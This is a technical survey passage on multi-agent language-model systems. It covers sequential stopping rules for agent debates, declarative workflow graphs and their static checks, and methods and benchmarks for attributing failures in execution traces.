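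*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts a classical statistical test, the sequential probability ratio test, to decide when to stop a debate. After each round, a judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The program calculates how much more likely this score is in debates that end correctly than in debates that end wrongly, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. With permitted error rates of 5%, the debate stops when the total rises above log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, which means useful agreement, or falls below −2.94, which means the question should go to a stronger model or a person. If the total crosses neither threshold within eight rounds, the program returns its best answer and labels it as such.

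Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents, on about 200 questions per test.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school mathematics | Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| | Five-round debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Vote on first answers | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
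| | Five-round debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32 |

In mathematics, the rule cut calls by almost three quarters compared with the five-round debate. On MMLU, debates using the rule ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions, although a simulation with assumed scores had predicted 2.4 rounds. The judge's scores averaged 0.93 in debates that ended correctly and 0.95 in those that ended wrongly, so they gave the program no basis for stopping. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the vote took the least computation on both tests.

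Morandi estimated the typical scores from only 40 debates per test. At 99% accuracy, 40 debates contain fewer than one failure on average, and at 94% they contain two or three. The program therefore had almost no data on failing debates. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for practical use, but the number of failures among them matters more than the total.

**How divided the agents are.** Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, measure disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

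*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that give answer *i*. *H* is zero if all agents agree. The debate stops when *H* falls below

*θ* = *H*_max (1 − *e*^(−0.14*n*)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *H*_max is the entropy if every option is equally popular. With three agents and four options, *θ* is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so only unanimity ends the debate. With seven agents *θ* is 1.25, and a bare majority of four to three (0.99) is enough.

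The formula becomes too permissive with many options. With seven agents and ten options, *θ* is 2.08, so even a 2–2–2–1 split, whose entropy is 1.95, would end the debate without a leading answer. Still, ending these debates early apparently did little harm. On exam questions with ten options, this rule scored highest for teams of seven copies of Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B (45.0%, 47.0% and 53.8%) and generally used fewer tokens than stopping at a majority.

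Bilgin and colleagues found no stopping rule that was best in every setting. With five agents and four options, unanimity did best for some teams, including a mixed one. Stopping at a majority was the most consistent choice for yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, a single agent beat the debates. Each test used only 100 questions, and the significance tests cover variation between five runs on the same questions, so the rankings may not hold for other questions.

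They also tried GPT-5 mini as a judge, which scored the arguments and stopped the debate if the same answer ranked first in two consecutive rounds. This helped weak models most, as one would expect when a stronger model chooses the answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator to decide separately when to stop and which answer to choose. With Llama 3.1 8B debaters, the full system averaged 57.3% over five tests. The average was 52.3% when the trained moderator only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when the moderator only chose the answer after three fixed rounds. An untrained moderator doing both jobs averaged 52.7%, so using the trained one only to decide when to stop brought no visible gain.

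### Choosing limits from logged runs

1. **Log runs with a generous limit.** Record every agent's answer after each round, the tokens used and whether the final result was correct. Continue until the log contains at least 20 failures, which takes more than 300 runs if the system is right 94% of the time.
2. **For a debate, calculate the accuracy at each round,** starting with a vote on the first answers. Choose the earliest round whose accuracy is within the noise of the best.
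3. **For other systems, look at when successful runs finished.** Suppose 100 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and 80 succeeded, 76 of them within seven rounds. The 20 failures all ran to the limit. A new limit of seven would lose four successes and cut the failed runs from 400 rounds to 140.
4. **Set the stall limit from successful runs too.** Find how many rounds in a row they went without progress before recovering, and allow slightly more. Then check that the round limit leaves enough time for each new plan.
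5. **Test any early-stopping signal on both successes and failures.** If agreement or a judge's score looks the same in both, leave it out and use the fixed limit.
6. **Decide what the user receives at each limit,** such as a labelled best guess or a referral to a person. Trigger every limit once to check.
7. **Try the limits on new runs and record which rule ended each one.** Morandi suggests recalibrating when the share of runs that end in agreement shifts by more than five percentage points. A change of model or domain calls for new logs.

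## Writing the system down as a declarative graph

A workflow graph records which agent acts next and when the run should stop. It lists the system's steps, the transitions between them and the condition on each transition. Developers can build the graph in program code or write it as data, usually in a YAML or JSON file that a framework loads and runs. The data form is called a declarative specification. It separates the order of work from the rest of the program, so a developer moving the system to another domain can see which steps have to change, although much of what makes the system work may lie outside the file.

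### Nodes, edges, conditions and state

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines a workflow graph as a set of nodes *V*, a set of directed edges *E*, one entry node *v*₀ and a set of exit nodes *F*. Each node has a kind, such as a model call, a tool, a router or a human approval. Each edge is direct, conditional, parallel or a loop.

To run the graph, an engine also needs a shared state *s*, a collection of named variables that the steps can read and change. At each step *t* the engine runs the current node, which updates the state, and then follows an edge whose condition *c* is true:

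*s*ₜ₊₁ = run(*v*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

*v*ₜ₊₁ = the node *u* for which *c*(*v*ₜ, *u*) is true in *s*ₜ₊₁

Exactly one condition should be true unless the steps run in parallel. If none is true, the run gets stuck at a node that was not meant to be the last. If two are true, the engine needs a rule for choosing between them. In Microsoft's YAML format, documented in *Declarative Workflows*, the engine follows the first condition that matches.

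In *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish workflow graphs, which set the order in which agents run, from topologies, which determine where messages go. For example, the fraud agent may run immediately after the billing agent without receiving the billing agent's reply.

### How an engine runs the graph

The refund request from the discussion of coordination patterns illustrates the main constructs. Suppose the billing and fraud agents start at the same time, the billing agent has three attempts to look up the payments, and a person approves every refund.

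1. The engine starts both agents and waits for both to finish. If they write to the same variable, the result could depend on which one finished last. Daunis (2025), in *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows*, describes an engine at PayPal that avoids this by giving each parallel step a separate context and merging the results in a fixed way.
2. If the payment lookup failed, an edge leads back to the billing agent. The condition on that edge needs a counter in the shared state, because the graph looks the same on the first attempt as on the third.
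3. A branch reads the fraud agent's result. A clear result leads to the approval step, and anything else leads to a member of staff.
4. The engine saves a checkpoint, which holds the state and the current position, and waits for the person's answer.
5. If the person approves, the refund agent pays the money back.

Microsoft's Agent Framework saves a checkpoint after every superstep, a round in which all the ready steps run before any later step starts. A program can reload the same YAML file and continue from the checkpoint, even on another machine. For this, the developer has to store the checkpoints on disk, because those kept in memory disappear when the program ends.

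Resuming a run can repeat work. If the program crashes after the refund agent has paid but before the engine has saved the next checkpoint, the resumed run may pay again, so the payment tool has to recognise repeated requests. A pause can also lose information held by a tool's server. According to Microsoft's *agent-framework-declarative 1.5.1* (2026), the Python package opens a new session for every call to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Any data the server stored only for the earlier session is therefore unavailable after an approval wait.

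### Code or data

In ordinary code the graph is often implicit. A function calls the triage agent, and an `if` statement decides which agent to call next. In LangGraph, the developer makes the graph explicit by adding each node and edge with a function call. In Google's Agent Development Kit, the developer builds it by nesting sequential, parallel and loop agents. A declarative file describes the graph without program code. Yue and colleagues note that such text formats are often easier to generate and edit, but that some are much easier to validate than others.

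Businesses described their processes this way long before language models, in notations such as BPMN and YAWL. According to *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), these notations suit work by people and conventional tools but have no built-in way to represent autonomous agents or disagreement between them.

The restrictions on a graph matter more than its file format. In *Substrate-Portable Execution for Production LLM Workflows* (2026), developers can write a workflow in Java or JavaScript and get the same graph from either. The guarantee that the graph behaves the same on different platforms depends on banning arbitrary input and output and any changes to the graph during a run. A YAML file that calls unrestricted custom functions would not have that guarantee.

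Microsoft recommends YAML for standard patterns and for workflows that change often or that non-developers need to edit. It recommends code for complex logic and maximum control. Both produce the same kind of workflow object in Agent Framework, so a developer can combine them.

### The support desk

Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026) introduces the finished format with a support-desk example. The run starts when a conversation begins. A triage agent reads the request and returns an object, which the engine stores as `Local.Triage`. The engine then checks the object's `Category` field and calls the billing agent for "Billing", the sales agent for "Sales", and the support agent for anything else.

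A customer who reports a double payment should therefore get two agent turns, one from triage and one from billing. The file has no fraud check, so the company in the refund example would have to add one.

| Part of the file | What it does | What a new domain needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `OnConversationStart` | Starts the run | No change |
| `InvokeAzureAgent` | Calls an agent by name | No change, if the agents stay on a supported platform |
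| `If`, `then`, `else` | Chooses a branch | No change, if one category per request is enough |
| "Billing", "Sales" | Values that the conditions look for | New categories |
| The four agent names | Tell the engine which agents to call | New agents |
| `Local.Triage.Category` | Field that triage must fill in | A triage agent that fills in the same field |

The invoke and branch actions would work just as well for a university's admissions office, with categories such as "Fees" and "Housing". The domain knowledge is in the last three rows, but the file contains little of that knowledge besides names.

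The agents themselves are defined in a project on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting them. The project contains their role prompts, models and tools, as well as the instruction that makes triage return a `Category` field. Copying the file therefore copies only part of the system. Another company could load the file unchanged and find that its own project has no agent called BillingAgent, or has one with a different job.

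A workflow's version history can also miss changes that affect its behavior. Microsoft says Foundry's visual editor creates a new, unchangeable version each time someone saves a workflow. But if a colleague rewrites the billing agent's role prompt, the support desk may behave differently even though nobody has edited the YAML.

The final `else` hides mistakes. If triage returns "Refunds", "Billing question" or an empty field, neither comparison succeeds and the request goes to the support agent. The engine reports no error because the file routes every remaining case there. A developer could test explicitly for "Support" and use the final branch to log the unknown category and alert a person.

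In this example, the triage step specifies its conversation, but the three specialist steps don't, and they pass on no messages. Every specialist step in the routing example in Microsoft's documentation includes the conversation. Before reusing this shorter example, a developer should confirm that the specialists receive the customer's request.

### One file on four frameworks

The best-documented attempt at a format that works across frameworks is Oracle's Agent Spec. In *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) compare it to ONNX, a format that lets developers train a neural network in one library and run it in another. They cite AutoGen's replacement by Agent Framework as the sort of migration Agent Spec should make easier.

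An Agent Spec file can describe both the order of work and the agents, including their model settings, prompts and tools. Its control-flow edges determine which node can run next, and its data-flow edges carry an output of one node to an input of another. In the support desk, a control-flow edge would lead from triage to the branch, and a data-flow edge would carry the category. If several data-flow edges lead to one input, the node that ran most recently supplies the value.

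For security, the file contains no executable code. It lists each tool's name, description, inputs and outputs. If a tool runs alongside the agent, each new environment must already have that tool's code. A program called an adapter translates the file into a particular framework's objects.

Amini and colleagues ran the same agent files on four frameworks: Oracle's own WayFlow, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI. Each file described a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. The scores are percentages.

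| Test | Model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions, with web search) | GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 82.3 |
| BIRD-SQL (writing database queries) | GPT-4.1 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service in retail) | GPT-4.1 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
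| | GPT-4.1 mini | 60.1 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 51.5 |

Amini and colleagues conclude that the agents behave consistently across frameworks. The table shows that the same file runs on all four, which is useful, but the scores contradict that conclusion. With Llama, the choice of framework changed the SimpleQA score by 27 points, too large a gap to be explained by chance on a test of 1,000 questions. In customer service, GPT-4.1's scores varied by 11 points across frameworks, as much as LangGraph's score fell when it was moved to the smaller model.

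The differences arise because frameworks add their own instructions to the agent's prompt and request tool calls in different ways, and the file controls neither. AutoGen's adapter did badly with Llama partly because AutoGen could not handle tool calls outside a model's built-in format. No framework was best overall. CrewAI, for example, came first on SimpleQA and last in customer service.

The close scores on BIRD-SQL are weaker evidence of portability than they look. A single GPT-4.1 call without tools scored 54.4%, so the agent's tools added nothing there and the choice of framework had little room to affect the score. Speed still differed, with CrewAI taking 12.2 seconds per question and the others between 5.7 and 7.2.

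Workflow graphs ran on only two of the four frameworks, WayFlow and LangGraph, because AutoGen and CrewAI did not support flows made of fixed steps. On SimpleQA, a graph that broke questions into parts and checked its own answers scored 88.1% with WayFlow and 85.3% with LangGraph. On BIRD-SQL, a graph that planned, wrote and reviewed a query scored 55.5% with WayFlow and 55.9% with LangGraph. Single agents' scores differed by about as much between the two frameworks, so there is no sign yet that a graph transfers more faithfully than an agent. None of the tests covered a team of agents.

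The original version of the format had no parallel branches. Oracle's *agent-spec-26.1.0*, released in January 2026, added nodes for them and two patterns for teams. LangChain's *Open Agent Spec* documents an adapter that loads the files into LangGraph. Developers who use such an adapter should rerun the test tasks each time they change frameworks, just as they should after changing models.

### Components, workflow and search

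The support desk keeps its agents and its order of work separate because of how the platform is built. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar separation a design principle and describes a system with three graphs.

The component graph contains the agents and the environments they act in, such as a web browser. An edge means one component can use or read another. The workflow graph determines the order in which the components run. It has a start node, an end node, conditions on its edges and a shared set of variables. The search graph records the states a run has passed through, so the program can return to an earlier one and try something else. Zhang compares the three graphs to the variable declarations, the logic and the running state of a computer program.

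The web agent in Zhang's main example has two components, "Action" and "Finish". Both can use the browser, and "Finish" can also read the history of "Action". The workflow repeats "Action" until the variable `has_result` is true, then moves to "Finish", which writes the answer. The ordinary strategy follows a single path through the web. Other strategies expand the most promising state so far, let the agent go back a step, or run several attempts and pick one.

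Zhang tested these strategies with Qwen3.5-27B on web research and web navigation. Letting the agent go back gave the best results when the budget was large enough, and the single path used the least computation. Resetting the browser took 11.4% of the time for the strategy that expands the most promising state, compared with 1.3% for the single path.

This division helps with transfer because a developer can change one part and measure the effect while the others stay fixed. But the parts are not fully independent. Expanding the most promising state requires a score for each state, so the developer has to add a scoring agent to the component graph and a scoring step to the workflow. Returning to an earlier state also requires restoring the environment, which a program may be able to do by reloading a web page but can't do after issuing a refund.

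MyAG can also wrap a whole system as a single component of a larger one. For example, a web research system could be one step in a system for analysing papers. The developer chooses whether the inner system keeps its memory between calls. The framework is a research tool, and Zhang lists distributed deployment, access control and fault tolerance among the features it doesn't yet provide.

### Checks before the first run

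A program can find some faults in a workflow graph without calling a model. Xavier and colleagues built a checker that extracts the graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's kit. Its main checks are simple searches:

- Starting at the entry, it follows every edge forwards. If it never reaches an exit, no run can end there.
- Starting at the exits, it follows every edge backwards. If a run can reach a node that this search misses, the run can get trapped there, in a loop without an exit or at a dead end.
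- To test whether an approval step can be bypassed, it deletes all the human steps and searches again from the entry. If it can still reach the refund tool, some path pays money without approval.

In one example, an email system classifies a message, sends it to an urgent or a normal handler, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer forgot the edge from the normal draft to the sending step, so normal emails would never get a reply. A test with urgent emails would miss the error, but the checker prints the path that gets stuck.

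Xavier and colleagues tried the checker on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural faults, and ten had no human approval step, which is not always a mistake. The test shows that the checker finds planted faults, but it doesn't measure how common such faults are in practice. The test workflows had 5 to 12 nodes, and the checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

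The checker can raise false alarms and miss real faults. It flagged a brainstorming team whose agents take turns in an endless circle. Many such teams stop at a message limit, but the limit is a framework setting rather than an edge, so a check of the edges alone would flag them too. In LangGraph, the checker recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss one called "manager_approval".

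Its rules about order also have a gap. One rule requires a human review after an email draft, but as Xavier and colleagues define it, a run breaks the rule only if it produces a second draft before a review. A run that writes one draft and ends without a review would pass. The rule language also can't require one event to come before another, which a refund needs, but the search without human steps covers that case.

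Other tools check the contents of the steps. Daunis's compiler looks for undefined variables and for tool calls with missing or wrongly typed inputs. Agent Spec requires each component to list its inputs and outputs, and the loader compares this list with what the component's settings imply. Neither check could confirm that the triage agent returns a `Category` field if the agent is defined elsewhere, as in Microsoft's example. *Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further and writes workflow graphs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

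Checking the graph cannot establish that the triage agent classifies requests correctly. The support desk graph has no unreachable steps, dead ends or loops, so it would pass even if the triage agent labelled every request "Sales". The developer has to run the agent on requests with known categories and count the errors. If it is right 95% of the time, a desk with 1,000 requests a day sends 50 of them to the wrong branch. Checking the graph also cannot guarantee that a run will leave a loop that has an exit, since the exit condition may depend on what a model writes.

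### The case for files

Microsoft argues that product owners and architects can review a YAML file without reading framework code. Adding an approval step or branch often takes only a small change to the file, which a team can compare with the old version, review and release separately. Microsoft adds that nothing is lost at runtime, because the file becomes an ordinary workflow.

Daunis makes a similar case based on PayPal's trials in online shopping. Teams could test two versions of an agent by deploying two configurations, and immediately restore an earlier one when an agent caused problems. In a comparison on 1,000 customer sessions, development time fell from 48 hours to 16, and the time to make a change fell from 8.5 hours to 2. The declarative version had 220 lines instead of 850.

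These results come from one application at one company and were reported by the language's creator. The share of successful sessions also rose from 78% to 89%, which a change of notation can't explain by itself. The declarative version averaged 6.4 steps instead of 9.2, so the two versions must have worked differently. Some of the saving in time and code may also come from the simpler design.

### The costs

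A file with conditions needs a language for writing them. Microsoft uses Power Fx, which resembles spreadsheet formulas, so reviewers still have to read some code, although the file was supposed to spare them that. One of Microsoft's samples has a student agent and a teacher agent, and it ends in success when a formula finds "congratulations" in the teacher's reply. This check has the usual weakness of stopping at a phrase, and it is also case-sensitive in Power Fx, so it would miss "Congratulations!". The sample also has a limit of four turns, so the run ends even if the formula never finds the word.

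As of November 2026, Microsoft warns that Power Fx expressions don't work on Python 3.14 or 3.15, although the package installs on both. The support desk's two conditions are Power Fx expressions, so its routing depends on the Python version.

Workflow files also depend on the platform that runs them. According to Dev Leader's *Declarative Workflows*, the only agent provider that Microsoft supplies for its declarative runtime looks up agents in a Foundry project, so the site's developer wrote a replacement. The Python package lets a program register its own agents under the names in the file. It can also load agents from YAML, which would bring their definitions closer to the workflow, but Microsoft still calls that feature experimental and may change or remove it without notice.

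Even within Agent Framework, the pre-1.0 documentation describes different formats for C# and Python. A C# workflow receives its input as the user's last message, while a Python workflow can declare named inputs and outputs. Some actions existed in only one language, such as Python's loop that repeats until a condition is true.

Daunis reports that errors inside nested steps are hard to trace. Developers who need more control can call custom functions from the file, but a reader of the file can't see what those functions do because they are written in ordinary code elsewhere.

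The biggest limitation is that someone has to list the steps in advance. The support desk is a router, so it can send each request to only one specialist. The developer could add a "Billing and sales" branch for requests that concern both, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *GraphFlow* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed templates generalise poorly to unfamiliar tasks, and its system instead assembles a graph for each task from a shared stock of operations.

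A less drastic solution is to keep the predictable parts in the file and give the open-ended part to one step, which could be an agent with several tools or a manager like Magentic's. The graph can still guarantee that a person approves any refund if the agents inside that step cannot issue one themselves.

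## Finding out why a system failed

The best evidence for why a particular run gave a wrong answer is its execution trace, the log of every message, tool call and result in order. Checking the workflow graph can't explain what went wrong in that run. The final answer alone rarely reveals the mistake, because later agents often repeat an early error or build on it.

### The decisive error

Most research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at one step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. If *τ*′ is the new run, the original action was a decisive error when

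*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Many mistakes don't meet it. For example, if an agent misreads a web page and corrects itself two steps later, fixing the first reading would not change the outcome.

### Reading a trace backwards

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure in which a system had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings and answered five instead of six.

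- **Step 19** gives the answer, five. It repeats a count from step 16, so the error is older.
- **Step 16** is the comparison, by an agent called Assistant. It includes *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer*.
- **Step 12** is the search, by a browsing agent called WebSurfer. The table it retrieved has *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below, so the search supplied the right information.

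Putting *Demon Slayer* back raises the count to six. The decisive error is therefore at step 16, and Assistant is the responsible agent, which matches the human annotation. Blaming the search and rewriting WebSurfer's prompt would probably not have fixed the failure. It would be better to have a program compare the two lists.

The same method works for other traces:

1. Identify exactly what is wrong with the final output, such as a number, a missing requirement or the lack of any answer.
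2. Find the step that produced it and the earlier steps it drew on. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, find these by following handoffs and recurring numbers, names and phrases.
3. Compare what the agent received with what it produced. If the error was already in the input, move to the step that supplied it. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, let their diagnosing model move blame backwards only after checking the raw log.
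4. Stop where the input was sound and the output was wrong.
5. Read forwards from there. If a later agent corrected the error, look for another one.
6. Check that the agent could have done better with what it had. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) treat early exploration as normal, and trace a repeated bad strategy to the step that introduced it.

If the agent lacked a fact it needed, as might happen to the fraud agent in the refund example, the fault lies in a handoff or in the topology. To detect this, a developer needs a log of what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

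Reading traces is slow. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

### The MAST taxonomy

A trace can explain a single failure, but a developer also needs to know which kinds of failure are common to decide what to repair first. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for this purpose.

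The researchers collected traces from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The tasks included programming, mathematics, and general office and web work. Most runs used GPT-4o, and others used GPT-4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They later added the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

Expert annotators read about 150 traces without a fixed list of categories and drew the failure types from what they found. Three of them then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These annotators had worked out the definitions together, so a newcomer using the written definitions might agree with them less.

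OpenAI's language model o1 then labelled further traces. The revised edition of the study covers more than 1,600 traces. The table shows each failure type as a percentage of all failures found.

| Group | Failure type | Earlier edition | Revised edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeys the task specification | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| | Disobeys its role | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| | Repeats steps | 17.1 | 15.7 |
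| | Loses conversation history | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| | Withholds information | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0 | 13.2 |
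| Verification | Ends the run too early | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| | Checks little or nothing | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7 | 9.1 |

The three groups account for 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% of failures in the revised edition. Papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cite the earlier totals of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

These percentages are shares of failures, so the 15.7% for repetition doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs repeated steps. They also depend on which systems the researchers chose. AppWorld often ended too early, while OpenManus often repeated steps. Developers should therefore use the list of failure types but count how often each occurs in their own system.

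The list also suits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps depend on a shared process, and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST to describe failures in systems moved between domains.

### What a stronger model would remove

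Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't eliminate these failures, because many come from how the system is organized. The labels only partly support this, since the same label can apply whether a weak model or a bad design caused the failure.

A stronger model should reduce repetition, drift, disobeyed specifications and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning, because these failures all involve following instructions or keeping track of a long text. Together they make up 48% of the revised total. A stronger model would probably also have read the film table correctly, and it should make fewer format errors. When *MASLab* (2025) ran the AgentVerse system with the small model Qwen2.5-14B, badly formatted output caused 53% of the system's failures on one exam benchmark and 57% on competition mathematics.

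A stronger model can't use information it never receives, run a check it has no tool for, or end a run that only a turn counter can stop. Other failures might be fixed by changing either the model or the system. In one AppWorld trace, a phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the supervisor agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong one. With a stronger model, the phone agent might have sent the format unprompted, or the supervisor might have requested it. Adding a field for login requirements to the handoff message would make the fix depend less on the model.

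### Changing prompts and topology

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role prompts so that only a senior agent could end a discussion. Separately, they changed the topology from a one-way sequence to a loop. The loop ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all review comments, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

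In AG2, the original pair of agents solved mathematics problems using Python. One change added a verification section to the prompt. The other replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the run.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New topology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
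| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The first row has the largest gains but probably the fewest tasks. Its percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so luck could explain much of the difference. In AG2, the new prompt helped with both models, but the new topology clearly helped only with GPT-4o. Rewriting a prompt also takes less work than adding an agent, so it makes sense to try that first. Even the best version of ChatDev failed at most of the small programs, which is why Cemri and colleagues call for deeper changes to the design.

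### Naming the agent and the step automatically

Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the first benchmark for automatic failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The 126 runs from automatically generated teams have at most 10 steps, while the 58 from Magentic-One have up to 130.

GPT-4o judged the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would find the right step about 11.6% of the time.

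Bakish and colleagues used the same benchmark with newer models. Their system builds a graph of which steps reused earlier work, and a second agent then follows the links backwards while checking the log. The judges in this table did not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Generated teams: agent | Step | Magentic-One: agent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
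| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came with the newer model, and the graph added seven to nine points. Over both halves of the benchmark, Deng and colleagues, using GLM-5.2, identified the correct agent in 72.3% of failures and the correct step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0%. The best systems of 2026 still identify the wrong step in nearly half of these failures.

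Some of the errors may be miscounts. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of cases but came within one step in 46.7%. The benchmark numbers steps from zero, which is easy to get wrong. Printing a number beside every step in the log is a simple precaution.

Decisive steps are harder to find in long traces. Every GPT-4o method missed almost all of them in traces of 93 to 130 steps. Luo and colleagues instead give the judge a short overview and full details only of the steps that led to the result. On two benchmarks, one with traces averaging 156 steps, their method was slightly more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

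Judges can be useful even when many individual verdicts are wrong. All three GPT-4o methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent behind the most failures in the Magentic-One logs. A developer could use each agent's failure count to decide whose traces to read first.

### Why a judge's verdict needs checking

A judge usually predicts what would have happened after a correction, without testing it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticizes this practice because whether an error is decisive depends on what would actually happen. The human labels in Who&When have a similar weakness. Under the guideline, annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, so they could miss an earlier, smaller error by another agent whose correction would also have changed the outcome.

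A later benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels because its creators injected the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), they added one error to each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. But injected errors can be easier to recognize than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found the exact step of the error in 90.9% of the injected failures with text traces. When trained and tested on 218 natural failures, the same method found the exact step 27.1% of the time. The natural set is also much smaller and has longer traces, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

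*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found direct evidence of such a shortcut. In one agent's traces, the reasoning stopped at the injected error, and judges trained on the benchmark learned to look for the stopping point. These judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added task-related reasoning after the error. Scores for judges without this training fell by at most nine points.

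When assigning failure types, Cemri and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.77, with 94% accuracy, 83% precision and 77% recall. These rates imply that it reports a failure type in about 3% of the cases where that type is absent. If the same rates held for a type that occurs in 10 of 1,000 traces, the judge would flag about 8 of those correctly and nearly 30 others wrongly. Developers should therefore read the flagged traces before redesigning a system to prevent a rare failure. Even a correctly labelled failure may not be why a run failed, since verification failures are also frequent in successful runs.

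### Replacing a step or an agent and running again

A rerun tests a diagnosis directly. In the film example, it would work like this:

1. Restore the state just before step 16, including all messages and tool results. A saved checkpoint makes this possible.
2. Run the system from there ten times without changes, to see how often it succeeds anyway.
3. Replace Assistant's comparison with a correct one and run the rest ten times.
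4. Compare the success rates. Three successes without the correction and nine with it would be good evidence that the step matters. One success after the correction would be weak evidence, because the unchanged system also succeeds sometimes.

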